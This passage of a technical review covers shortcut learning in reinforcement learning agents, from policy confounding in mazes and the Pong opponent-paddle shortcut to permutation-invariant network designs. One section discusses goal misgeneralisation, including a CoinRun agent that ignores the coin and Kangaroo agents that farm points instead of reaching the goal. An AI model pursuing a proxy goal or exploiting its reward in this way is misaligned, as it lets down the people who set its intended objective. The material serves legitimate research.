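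The protection depended on the size of the replay buffer. DQN coped with the ice when the buffer held the last 100,000 steps, but when it held only 10,000, newer experience replaced the varied early trajectories and performance on the ice declined. In the T-maze, keeping 10 per cent of actions random fixed the problem for the small-buffer DQN, and replacing 20 per cent of PPO's actions with random ones stopped its performance from deteriorating.

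Random actions did not help in the third maze, Key2Door, where the agent must collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. In training, the agent starts near the key, so it normally has the key by the time it approaches the door. In the test, it starts near the door without the key. Suau later calculated, for a slightly different version of the maze, that even an agent moving at random has the key on 83 per cent of its visits to the cell beside the door. Random actions near the key therefore rarely produce the test situation, in which the agent is near the door without the key. They can also be dangerous in real applications.

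Broader experience can also help an agent in new environments. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, illustrate this with a cross-shaped world in which the agent must reach the centre. Each of four training versions has its own background colour and starts the agent on a different arm. The test version has a white background, which the agent has never seen. If the agent always goes straight to the centre during training, it sees each colour with only one correct action, so the colour perfectly predicts the action. If it also visits the other arms, it sees every colour with every correct action, and the correlation disappears.

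Training on extra states can also make an agent's estimates of future reward less accurate, which can introduce new spurious correlations. When Weltevrede and colleagues added random moves to DQN's training data in a world of four connected rooms, the agent's estimates got worse, even though its performance on unseen layouts improved slightly. Their alternative, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a period of pure exploration and then lets the agent pursue its task from wherever it ends up. In the four rooms, this gave more accurate estimates and better generalisation than adding random moves.

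### The advantage function

In *Breaking Habits*, Suau argues that a common ingredient of on-policy algorithms already weakens policy confounding. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely in proportion to a score. One possible score is Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. Another is the advantage, which subtracts the average value of the situation as the agent represents it:

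A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s))

The usual reason for the subtraction is that it makes the updates less noisy. Suau's argument concerns states that the representation fails to tell apart. Let p be the probability of one particular state and action among all those that look the same to the agent, and let Q̃ be the average score of the others. Then V(Φ(s)) = pQ + (1 − p)Q̃, and substituting this gives

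A(s, a) = (1 − p)(Q(s, a) − Q̃)

The factor 1 − p approaches zero as a state-action pair becomes more common, so common pairs produce small updates while rare pairs keep most of their weight.

Suau works this out for Key2Door. The observation now includes whether the agent has the key, but the representation being studied keeps only the agent's location. The table shows the scores for moving right towards the door from the cell beside it.

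| Chance of choosing the best action | Chance of having the key | Q with key | Q without key | Advantage with key | Advantage without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 1 | 0 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 1 | 0 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q as the score, every ordinary trip to the door strongly reinforces the rule "move right in this cell". Moving right without the key scores 0, so it doesn't weaken that rule. With the advantage as the score, an ordinary trip has almost no effect once the policy is good, while moving right without the key receives a strong negative update.

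The experiments used PPO and a simpler policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, in Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and the altered mazes, whereas agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. In the T-maze, the Q-trained agents ended up largely ignoring the signal outside the starting cell, while the advantage-trained agents used it throughout. The advantage-trained agents also kept taking varied routes, which may explain part of their success, because the formula can only reweight situations that still occur in the data.

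This seems to contradict the earlier failures of PPO, which uses advantages by default. Suau hypothesises that those failures occurred because most implementations of PPO normalise the advantages in each batch of data, bringing them to a standard scale. When nearly all the advantages are tiny, normalisation makes them large again and undoes the effect. In Key2Door, agents trained with normalisation failed the altered test, while agents trained without it passed.

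Subtracting V does not change the update averaged over unlimited data. It helps because each batch is a small sample that may contain only the common case. Larger batches should therefore help agents trained on Q-values. They did in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the T-maze.

The formula also requires Q to reflect the full state, which it does when the algorithm estimates Q at least partly from the rewards the agent later received. If Q came from a network that missed the same information, the formula would no longer hold in this form. All three mazes were built to expose policy confounding, and Suau draws no conclusion about larger problems and does not guarantee that the resulting representation is causal.

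### Two cells that must stay apart

In the T-maze, policy confounding does no harm until something pushes the agent off its path, but it can also stop an agent from finding the best policy. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) shows this with a maze that splits into two branches. The agent has an 80 per cent chance of entering the top branch and otherwise enters the bottom one. Each branch is a corridor of five cells, where every move to the right earns 1 point.

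In the last cell of each corridor, the agent can move right or up. Moving right earns 1 point in either branch. Moving up leads to a bonus in the top branch, worth about 5 points after discounting, and to a penalty in the bottom branch, worth about −45. The best policy therefore moves up in the top branch and right in the bottom one.

An agent that always moves right gets the same reward in both final cells, so it has almost no reason to represent them differently. Once it has merged them, it must choose the same action in both. Moving up then earns 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 45 = −5 on average, which is worse than moving right. Moving right is therefore the best choice under the merged representation, so the agent keeps doing it and gets little evidence that the cells differ.

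PPO gave the two cells the same internal code and reached a return of about 4.8, the value of always moving right, while the best policy earns about 8. The network had 256 codes available for only 16 states, so a shortage of codes was not the cause. These agents observed the maze as pixels, but the argument doesn't depend on the format of the observation.

DeepSPI, Delgrange and colleagues' algorithm, kept the cells apart and reached a return of about 8. It trains the representation to predict rewards and the next representation, and adds the prediction errors to the PPO objective that discourages large policy changes. Their theory bounds how often states with clearly different values can end up close together in the representation, provided the prediction errors are small and the new policy stays near the old one. The maze result is a median over 10 runs in one purpose-built environment.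 DeepSPI also scored higher than PPO overall on a set of Atari games with added randomness, though it took about 3.6 times as long to run. Those scores do not measure how well it copes when something forces it off its usual trajectories.

### Walking robots and racing drones

Evidence from larger problems is less direct. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) tested simulated walking robots in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* by letting one trained agent take over partway through another's successful run. The body, the physics and the task stayed the same. On a humanoid robot, PPO agents failed in 3.9 per cent of ordinary tests but in 81.6 per cent of takeovers from other PPO agents. For SAC, an off-policy algorithm that encourages varied actions, the figures were 0.92 and 38.0 per cent.

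The agents had learned different postures for keeping their balance, and the states they visited hardly overlapped. On a four-legged robot, which is much harder to tip over, failure rates after a takeover were at most about 10 per cent. Suau and colleagues interpret the humanoid result as a simple form of policy confounding. But the experiment does not identify a variable that the agents had stopped using, so they may instead never have learned to recover from unfamiliar postures. Either way, their habits limited what they could do, even though the environment had not changed. Restarting SAC agents during training from states on their own earlier trajectories cut the failure rate to less than a third in most settings.

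A similar pattern appears in drone racing, where a drone must fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained separate agents, each on a single track. The agents were given no reference path, but each appeared to end up tracking one trajectory. On 40 unseen tracks, these agents had a success rate of 0.0 per cent, compared with 69.8 per cent for an agent trained on many tracks.

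Two small tests support this interpretation. In the first, the experimenters added a gate to a figure-of-eight track, on the path the agent already flew. The drone did not have to change course, but it became unstable and crashed after passing the new gate. In the second, an agent trained on one track and tested on another turned the wrong way at the first gate, in the direction its training track had required. The single-track agent's estimates of future reward were also high only along one narrow corridor through the gate, while those of the agent trained on many tracks were high across a wider region.

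None of these tests isolates a particular spurious feature. The extra gate changes which gate counts as the next one, so the network receives unfamiliar inputs even though the best path is the same. The observation also includes the drone's previous action, the input that misled the cloned policies of de Haan and colleagues, but Green and colleagues do not report a test without it. The agents still failed when given a short list of relevant quantities: the drone's orientation and velocities, and the positions of the next gate relative to the drone and of the following gate relative to the next. Describing the gates by relative position did not stop agents from specialising in the one track they had flown.

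## Shortcuts found in agents that observe clean lists of entities

Some of the shortcuts described so far relied on visual details, such as the scoreboard and clouds in Sonic. A correct list of entities leaves out clouds and textures, and the designer can leave out the score too. Agents trained on such a list can still learn a shortcut instead of the intended rule when the spurious feature is itself a correct entry in the list. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* that describing Pong by its objects does not break the correlation between the opponent's paddle and the ball.

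### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents on nine Atari games using lists of objects that were almost free of errors because they were read from the game's memory. Each object had a type, a current and a previous position, a size, a colour and, where available, an orientation. Fixed formulas computed relations, such as the distance between two objects along each axis. A small neural network learned to choose actions from these quantities with PPO over 20 million frames. The VIPER algorithm then converted the network into a decision tree, a series of simple comparisons that a person can read.

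A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. The list-based agents averaged 17.2, compared with 16.4 for agents trained on pixels, 14.6 for human players and −20.7 for random play. Delfosse and colleagues found a problem that was not apparent from these scores when they followed the decision tree through a typical moment of play. The tree chose the movement from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

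To measure the correlation behind this, they let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation between the two heights was 99.6 per cent, and the Spearman rank correlation was 99.5 per cent. Since the agent played at random, its behaviour cannot have created the correlation, unlike in the mazes of the previous section.

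With a correlation of 99.6 per cent, the agent can predict the ball's height from the opponent's accurately enough to play. The prediction is typically off by 9 per cent of the standard deviation of the ball's height. If the ball's height is spread evenly over the 156 pixels in which the paddle can move, that is about 4 pixels, a quarter of the height of the agent's 16-pixel paddle.

### Why a flickering ball favours the opponent

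Because the opponent's paddle lags behind the ball, the ball should still be a slightly better signal. However, the game's rendering leaves the ball out of some frames, while the paddle stays visible. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that this makes the paddle the more reliable signal.

The linear rule from the simplified game, p = w₁b + w₂e, shows how strong this effect can be. Measure heights from the middle of the screen, and suppose that the list gives the ball's height as 0 whenever the ball is missing, which happens at random in a fraction q of frames. Let B be the average of b², and let σ² be the variance of the opponent's lag. In frames with a visible ball, the best choice is again w₁ + w₂ = 1. In the other frames, the rule has only the opponent to go by. The expected squared error is then

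q(1 − w₂)²B + w₂²σ²

and it is smallest at

w₂ = q / (q + σ²/B)

The measured correlation corresponds to a σ²/B of about 0.008. The best weight on the opponent is 0 with no flicker, 0.56 if the ball is missing from one frame in a hundred, and 0.86 if it is missing from one frame in twenty.

With flicker, training therefore rewards the shortcut, whereas without it the shortcut only ties with the right rule or does slightly worse. A neural network could do better than this linear rule by using the opponent's position only when the ball is missing, or by working out the ball's position from earlier frames. But it would have to learn these more complicated rules, when it can already win by following the opponent.

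### Hiding and freezing the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues tested the trained agents in two altered games. In one, the opponent plays normally but is invisible to the agent. In the other, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it. With the opponent hidden, both the list-based and pixel-based agents fell to the level of random play.

The two tests complement each other. Hiding the opponent leaves the game unchanged but gives the network an input it has never seen, which could by itself cause failure. Freezing the opponent leaves it in an ordinary position, where only its relation to the ball is new, but this changes the dynamics and might make the game harder. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues ruled this out for pixel agents. PPO agents trained on the original game scored 16.0 in that version and −12.6 against the still opponent, but agents trained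 against the still opponent scored 18.1. Human players, who were much weaker at the game, scored about the same in both versions (−13.7 and −12.2).

A later comparison suggests that a clean list can make this shortcut worse. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on several kinds of input, including a list of object attributes from the last two frames, the image with everything except the objects blacked out, and a separate black-and-white image for each type of object. The scores are averages over the middle half of the test games.

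| Input | Original Pong | Still opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of objects | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |
| Greyscale pixels | 21.0 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Image with only the objects | 21.0 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| One image per object type | 21.0 | 12.4 | 21.0 |

The agent that observed a list lost every point against the still opponent. The agents that observed masked images could also see the opponent but did much better. Blüml and colleagues attribute this to the agents' convolutional networks, which process an image in small neighbourhoods. The ball is close to the agent's own paddle when the agent hits it, while the opponent is on the far side of the screen. In a list, the opponent's vertical position is as easy to use as the ball's.

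This explanation fits the Pong results, but masked images did not show a consistent advantage in other games. When Blüml and colleagues tested six pixel-based algorithms against the still opponent in Pong, five fell from positive scores to between −13 and −18, while IMPALA, which used a more complex network, fell only from 9 to 6.

### Deleting the opponent from the list

To remove the shortcut from the list-based agents, Delfosse and colleagues took the opponent off the list, along with other inputs they considered unnecessary, such as colours, and trained new agents. These could play with the opponent hidden, as expected of agents that never receive its position. They also scored 17.5 in the original game, about the same as before, which shows that an agent can win without this information. It wins by returning the ball at steep angles, which makes the ball hard for the opponent to reach.

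Someone had to read the decision tree and know that the agent didn't need the opponent as an input before deleting it. In a game where the best shot depends on where the opponent stands, the same deletion would remove a relevant feature. A later section covers methods that learn which inputs to remove.

Delfosse and colleagues also describe a fix that keeps the opponent in the list. They gave the agent extra reward for keeping its paddle close to the ball, and found that the resulting agent did not rely on the opponent. Unlike the ordinary reward, the extra reward penalises even small errors, so the difference between following the ball and following the opponent matters at every step.

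### StarCraft policies that see only a clock

In Pong, the agent relied on the wrong entity, but in some environments an agent can do well without observing any entity. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of 14 battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. Each agent normally observes the health, shields and positions of nearby allies and enemies.

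In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that observed only which unit they controlled and how many steps had passed. They used the standard algorithms MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, and QMIX, which learns a joint value for the whole team's actions. The paper plots win rates as training curves and describes the results by map. The numbers and letters in map names stand for units, so 3s5z has three stalkers and five zealots on each side.

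| Maps | Best result with only identity and time step |
|---|---|
| 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane | win rate indistinguishable from that of policies with full observations |
| 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m | high win rate, but well below that of policies with full observations |
| MMM2, 2c_vs_64zg | good win rate with QMIX (on 2c_vs_64zg, MAPPO learned nothing) |
| 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor | no good policy with either algorithm |

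These policies work because each battle on a map begins with the same units in the same places, and little that follows is random. If nothing were random, a fixed sequence of actions for each unit would be optimal, and a policy could choose each action from the time step alone. The timer in Sonic offered a similar shortcut. The policies still had some information about the enemy because, like ordinary SMAC agents, they received a list of the actions currently available, and an attack is available only when the enemy is in range.

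The experiment shows that the shortcut exists, but not that agents with full observations take it. A second experiment by Ellis and colleagues comes closer to showing this. They took QMIX agents trained with full observations and trained another network to predict the agents' estimates of future reward from input in which all information about allies and enemies was set to zero. The typical prediction error peaked at about 15 per cent of the average estimate and was 5 to 10 per cent for most of an episode. The time step was therefore nearly enough to predict the agents' estimates, though the agents may still have used the entities to choose their actions.

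SMACv2, the revised benchmark, makes three changes:

- It draws the types of units in each team at random for every battle.
- It randomises their starting positions. The two sides either mirror each other across the map, or the enemies surround the agents' team.
- It replaces the uniform sight and attack ranges of the old maps with the different ranges that units have in StarCraft II, subject to a minimum attack range.

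Policies given only the timestep and agent ID failed to learn a good strategy on any of the new maps. Algorithms with full observations won about half their battles when the teams were equal in size, and very few when the enemy had extra units. SMACv2 draws its training and test battles from the same distribution, so success there shows that an agent responds to the entities it observes, but not that it would cope with an enemy that fights differently.

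### Why importance maps missed the shortcut

An importance map, or saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In Pong, the maps for pixel agents trained with PPO and DQN highlighted the ball and both paddles. The performance of the same kinds of agents collapsed when the opponent disappeared, even though the maps seemed consistent with good play, in which a skilled player watches the ball and aims away from the opponent.

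The maps were misleading because they show which parts of the input a network is sensitive to, but not how it uses them. For example, a rule that puts a weight of 0.14 on the ball and 0.86 on the opponent depends on both, as does a rule that follows the ball and aims away from the opponent. The maps were more useful in Sonic because a highlighted scoreboard is itself suspicious, but Song and colleagues still confirmed the suspicion by changing what the agent could see. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps for reinforcement learning and found many of the resulting explanations subjective and impossible to falsify. They tested such explanations by intervening on Atari games, and concluded that the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for explaining behaviour.

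An intervention changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. For Pong, this means comparing

π(a | b, e) with π(a | b, e′)

where the ball is at the same height b in both cases and the opponent is at two different heights. If the agent's action follows the opponent when the best action has not changed, the agent is using a shortcut. Recordings of normal play cannot provide this comparison.

Dillies and colleagues ran into the same limit with COMET, a tool that searches for formulas describing how a game's memory changes from step to step. From about 8,000 steps of Pong, COMET found the memory cell for the ball's vertical speed, but it also identified that cell as the source of the opponent's speed. The real rule compares the heights of the ball and the paddle. The search favored the simpler formula, which was right on most steps. Dillies and colleagues propose to fix such errors by having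 the tool change the ball's speed and check whether the opponent's movement changes directly as a result.

### ReCCoVER

Delfosse and colleagues knew which entity to hide because they could read the decision tree. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, describe a more systematic test that needs no readable policy. It has five steps:

1. Find critical states, where the agent expects at least as much future reward as in any state it could reach with its next action. These are often moments just before a large reward.
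2. Train a second network that contains a separate policy for each chosen subset of the features. In every training episode, the algorithm picks a subset at random and hides the other features.
3. In each critical state, force one feature to a new value and leave the others as they were. Keep the altered state only if it was rare in the agent's experience. With the threshold used in the experiments, this means that it occurred at most once.
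4. Run the original policy and the subset policies from the altered state for a few steps. If a subset policy does much better than the original, flag a shortcut.
5. Inspect the flagged cases, work out in which part of the environment the shortcut does harm, and retrain the agent to use the better subset there.

Forcing a feature to a new value can make the task impossible, for example by moving the goal out of reach, in which case every policy fails. The comparison in the fourth step helps distinguish this from a failure caused by the policy. If a policy that ignores some feature succeeds where the original fails, the task was possible, and the original's use of that feature is a likely cause of its failure.

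Gajcin and Dusparic tested ReCCoVER on a taxi that must pick up a passenger in a small grid and drive to a destination. They added a description of the passenger that was strongly correlated with the destination. To produce a flawed agent, they scrambled the destination during training, so the agent had to rely on the description. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and flagged 4, all at drop-off, one for each possible destination. It flagged none of the pick-ups, where the destination doesn't matter yet. When they retrained the agent with the recommended features, ReCCoVER flagged no states.

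In the second example, the agent drove a car behind another car at a traffic light. The flawed agent ignored the light and copied the car in front, which normally obeyed it. ReCCoVER flagged the case in which the car in front drives through a red light, because the agent followed it. A policy that ignored the other car's action did better there, but ignoring that action away from the red light could cause a collision. Because the same entry in the observation can be spurious in one state and relevant in another, deleting it everywhere, the approach used in Pong, would be the wrong repair here.

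The experimenters planted both shortcuts and included the right subset of features among the few they tried (four for the taxi and three for the car). The results show that the method can confirm a suspected shortcut, but not that it can find an unknown one in a large observation. Five features have only 32 subsets, but the default highway-env list of five vehicles with five attributes each has more than 33 million. Gajcin and Dusparic say the main obstacles to wider use are the growth in the number of subsets and the manual inspection in the last step.

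### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of CoinRun, where the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully to the end and ignored the coin. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts goal misgeneralisation with capability misgeneralisation, in which the agent acts incompetently in the new situation.

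Delfosse and colleagues place the Pong shortcut in the first category, with "follow the opponent" as the unintended goal. The label fits only loosely under the stricter definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which requires that the agent still have the abilities needed for the intended goal in the new situation. The Pong agent can move its paddle to any height, but if it never learned to judge the ball's position without relying on the opponent's paddle, it lacks an ability that the game requires. A score of −21 doesn't separate the two cases, since an agent that skilfully follows the wrong paddle and an agent that moves at random both lose.

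The label suits the flawed taxi better, because such an agent could drive competently to the wrong address. It doesn't suit the StarCraft policies, which repeat a sequence of actions and would have no recognisable goal if the starting positions changed. It also doesn't suit agents that do the wrong thing in training because it earns more reward. In Kangaroo, Delfosse and colleagues found that agents stayed on the bottom floor punching monkeys instead of climbing to the joey, because punching earned more points. The fault there lay in the reward, since the agents were pursuing exactly what it measured.

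The distinction affects the choice of remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. A more accurate model makes the agent more competent, but if its goal is wrong, it also gets better at pursuing that goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that the two failures are often hard to tell apart in practice, because pursuing the wrong goal can look like incompetence. In Pong, the paddle's movements would be more informative than the score, because an agent with the wrong goal would keep its paddle level with the motionless opponent wherever the ball went.

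## Invariance to identity, order, number and position

A designer can rule out some shortcuts before training by building the policy so that certain changes to the list of entities can't affect it. For entity observations, the main changes are renaming the entities, reordering the rows, adding or removing entities, and moving the whole scene. For example, a policy that never receives entity names can't depend on them, and one that receives only distances can't depend on where the scene lies on the map.

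### Invariance and equivariance

Let g be a transformation of the input x, such as swapping two rows. A function f is invariant under g if, for every x,

f(gx) = f(x)

and equivariant if

f(gx) = g f(x)

An invariant function gives the same output when its input is transformed, while the output of an equivariant function changes in the corresponding way. For a self-driving car, the decision to brake should be invariant to the order of the other vehicles in the input list. An action such as "follow the vehicle in row 3" should be equivariant, so if that vehicle moves to row 5 of the list, the action should become "follow the vehicle in row 5".

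These properties are safe to impose only if the environment has the matching symmetry. A transformation is a symmetry of a decision process if applying it to states and actions together leaves the rewards and the dynamics unchanged:

R(gs, ga) = R(s, a)

P(gs′ | gs, ga) = P(s′ | s, a)

*Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances* (Cioba, Kayal et al., 2026) shows that at least one optimal policy is then equivariant, so an agent loses nothing by considering only equivariant policies. It also has less to learn. For a learner that stores its estimates in a table, the relevant size of the problem falls from the number of state-action pairs to the number of groups of pairs that the symmetry turns into one another. In the earlier example of entities with ten possible conditions each, ignoring order reduces the thousand states of three entities to 220 and the million states of six to 5,005.

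### Renaming and reordering

A flat network receives the list as one long vector and has separate weights for each place in it. For example, in the simplified Pong game, the ball might be at height 10, the opponent at 5 and the agent's paddle at 4. Each row contains a type code (1 for the ball, 2 for the opponent, 3 for the agent) and a height.

| | Ball listed first | Opponent listed first |
|---|---|---|
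| Flat vector | (1, 10, 2, 5, 3, 4) | (2, 5, 1, 10, 3, 4) |
| Summed encoding | (10, 5, 4) | (10, 5, 4) |

Both lists describe the same moment. A rule that reads the ball's height from the second number of the flat vector sends the paddle to 10 for one list and to 5 for the other. A flat network could learn to check the type codes, but it would have to do so separately for each place in the vector. Three entities can be ordered in 6 ways, and ten in 3,628,800.

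The summed encoding applies the same function φ to every row and adds up the results. In this example, φ writes the height in the first, second or third place according to the type, and zeros elsewhere. The ball becomes (10, 0, 0), the opponent (0, 5, 0) and the agent (0, 0, 4). Their total is the same in any order, and a second function ρ turns it into the output:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ))

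In practice φ and ρ are neural networks, and training adjusts both. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) proved that this form covers every function that ignores order, provided the entities' attributes come from a countable set such as the whole numbers. For continuous attributes, the proof covered only lists of a fixed size. *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) later showed that when each entity has one continuous attribute, the simplest case, a total made of p numbers is enough for any continuous function of up to p entities. For example, two cars at 10 and 30 metres have the same summed distance as two cars at 15 and 25 metres. But the sums of the squared distances are 1,000 and 850, so a total containing both sums distinguishes the pairs.

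The same construction is also invariant to renaming if each row contains an entity's type but not its name. The designer then has to decide which entities are interchangeable. Two monkeys in Kangaroo are interchangeable, but the ball and the opponent in Pong are not. If the rows contained only heights, a ball at 10 with an opponent at 5 would have the same encoding as a ball at 5 with an opponent at 10, so no rule using that encoding could be right in both cases.

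### Attention over entities

A network that sums over entities encodes each one separately, so ρ has to extract any relations between them from the total. Attention compares the entities first. For each entity, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It scores every pair of entities by multiplying one entity's query with the other's key, and turns each entity's scores into weights that add up to one. The entity's output is the weighted average of all the values.

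Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, give a short proof that attention is equivariant. Let P be the matrix that reorders the rows. Queries, keys and values come from each row separately, so reordering the input turns the values V into PV and the table of weights A into PAPᵀ. The output becomes

PAPᵀPV = PAV

because PᵀP is the identity matrix. This is the old output AV with its rows reordered. However, Transformers, the networks built from attention layers, commonly add a learned vector to each row to mark its place in the list. These vectors stay where they are when the entities move, so the network is no longer equivariant.

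Thakur and Singhal measured the effect in a simulated task where three agents have to spread out over three landmarks. Their Transformer used learned vectors for each agent's identity and for its place in the list. When they shuffled the list without changing the scene, the preferred action changed for 49.8 per cent of agents on average.

They then added a penalty during training for outputs that did not follow the reordering. A weak penalty reduced the changes to 19.6 per cent, but the share of steps on which all three agents chose the same action rose from 18.7 to 73.9 per cent. A policy that always gives every agent the same output is perfectly equivariant, so a policy can avoid the penalty through uniform behaviour as well as through genuine symmetry. With four agents, a penalty of the same strength made all of them choose the same action at every step, although Thakur and Singhal ran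 this test with only one random seed. The uniform policy would pass the shuffling test, and in this run it also had the highest return of all the settings (−28.0, compared with −58.4 without the penalty), so neither measure would have revealed the problem.

A network that is equivariant by construction needs no penalty. *SPECTra* (Park, Seong and Ko, 2025) presents one for teams in SMACv2, the revised StarCraft benchmark. The query comes only from the acting agent's own row, so the result is a single weighted average that doesn't depend on the order of the other rows. Computation grows linearly with the number of entities rather than quadratically. The network values an attack on an enemy by comparing its summary of the situation with that enemy's encoding, so the value stays the same when the enemy appears in a different row.

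In battles with ten units on each side, the better of the two SPECTra versions outperformed two earlier designs, with about half as many parameters as one and a third as many as the other. It did better still when the first 30 per cent of its training used five-against-five battles, which was possible because the same network accepts both team sizes. As in the earlier StarCraft experiments, the enemy's behaviour did not change.

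### Adding and removing entities

A sum or a weighted average accepts any number of entities without being invariant to their number. The output should usually change when another car appears, but the function that encodes each car stays the same. The output should ignore only the empty rows that software adds as padding, and the network needs a marker, such as highway-env's presence column, to leave them out.

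In an early demonstration, Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to add up at most 10 digits at a time and tested them on up to 100. The summed encoder generalised much better than recurrent networks, which read the digits one after another. The task suits a summed encoder unusually well, because the correct answer is itself a sum.

*Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2024) describes a more demanding test in Yawning Titan, a simulator in which an attacker spreads through a computer network. At each step, the defending agent picks one computer and either makes it less vulnerable or restores it to its original state. Each step's reward is the fraction of computers that are not compromised, so a 100-step episode earns at most 100. The agent observes how vulnerable each computer is and whether it is compromised, but not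 how the computers are connected.

A flat policy and a Transformer policy with one shared encoder, both trained with PPO on networks of 10, 20 and 40 computers, learned well when the connections stayed the same in every episode. When each episode had a new random network, the Transformer still learned well but the flat policy struggled. In a fixed network, each position in the input vector always refers to the same computer, so a flat policy can learn how to treat that computer, but in random networks the computer in a given position has a different role in every episode.

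The flat policies could not run on networks of a different size. The Transformers could, and the table gives their average returns, without further training, on 1,000 random networks of each size.

| Trained on | Tested on 10 | Tested on 20 | Tested on 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 computers | 93.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |
| 20 computers | 93.8 | 96.2 | 95.5 |
| 40 computers | 92.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |

Returns are generally higher on larger networks because the same attacker compromises a smaller fraction of the computers. Transfer between sizes reduced returns very little on average, but some episodes went badly. On networks of 10 computers, the worst return was 16.1 for the policy trained on 40 and 91.0 for the policy trained on 10.

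The Transformer and the flat network also used different PPO software and learning rates. Symes Thompson and colleagues expect this to affect the small difference on fixed networks, but not the large one on random networks. The attacker followed the same rules throughout, so the experiment tests new arrangements of familiar computers, not a new kind of attack.

Larger scenes can differ in more than the number of entities. In *Position*, Zighem and Vie (2026) trained a network to plan in small decision processes of any layout, treating the states as interchangeable. They expect that moving from about 50 states to about 500 would need more than permutation equivariance, because the larger graph also differs in how its states are connected and how far apart they are.

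### Moving the whole scene

To make a representation invariant to shifts, a designer can subtract the agent's position from every other position. If the whole scene moves by k, the difference stays the same:

(xᵢ + k) − (x_agent + k) = xᵢ − x_agent

Distances have the same property. Angles measured from the agent's heading also stay the same when the whole scene rotates.

Mesbah and Wu's experiment with moved rooms compares such inputs directly. The agent lives in a grid world called FourRooms, where it can turn left, turn right or move forward by one cell. Mesbah and Wu tried three inputs:

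- global position and the direction the agent faces
- distances to the nearest obstacle or wall in front, behind, left and right, plus the direction
- all of these together

They used two methods, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, that learn a world model, meaning a network that predicts the effects of the agent's actions. For each method and input, they trained six models in one room for 100,000 steps. They then froze the models and measured the error of their one-step predictions elsewhere. The generalisation gap is

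G = log₁₀(error in the new room / average error in the training room)

A gap of 0 means no loss of accuracy, and a gap of 1 means ten times the error.

The gap grew in unseen rooms for both Dyna-Q and TD-MPC when the input was global position, especially where the coordinates were far outside the training range. The gap was much more stable when the input was distances, and the combined input gave results in between. Since the rooms also differed in layout, Mesbah and Wu ran a separate test in which they moved the training room, obstacles included, by 26 or 39 cells. The room is 13 cells wide, so even the smaller shift put every horizontal coordinate outside the training range. Models that used global position became less accurate as the shift grew, while those that used distances stayed far more stable.

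Mesbah and Wu warn that the distance input is an "optimistic reference" because they designed it to be insensitive to such shifts. When a room moves together with its obstacles, the four distances do not change, so good predictions in that case follow almost directly from the choice of input. Mesbah and Wu consider the combined input closer to real observations, which tend to mix stable and unstable information.

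The result for the combined input is more informative, because these models received all the distances and still generalised worse than models that received only the distances. In a single room with fixed obstacles, global position predicts a blocked move as well as the distances do, so training does not favour the distances. Similarly, the ball and the opponent in Pong are equally good predictors during training.

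Training also did not make TD-MPC's internal representation invariant. Mesbah and Wu fitted a linear formula to predict the agent's direction or position in the room from this representation, but a formula fitted in the training room did not always work in the other rooms. They measured prediction errors, not rewards, so the study doesn't show how well an agent would perform its task with each input.

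### When the symmetry is wrong

Identity sometimes matters. If two robots have identical entries in the list, swapping them leaves the input unchanged, so an equivariant network must give both the same output. It can't send them to different landmarks unless something else distinguishes them, such as a name or a random choice. Thakur and Singhal note that identity vectors can help agents specialise, though these vectors also tie behaviour to places in the list.

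One remedy is to make the information that distinguishes an entity one of its attributes. *Positional Attention-based Graph Neural Network for Learning Permutation Non-equivariant Wireless Policies* (2026) does this for antennas, where the right policy is not always equivariant, by adding a vector to the input with one element for each antenna. If the antennas change places in the list, their elements move with them, so the network can be equivariant and still treat the antennas differently. The type column serves the same purpose in Pong.

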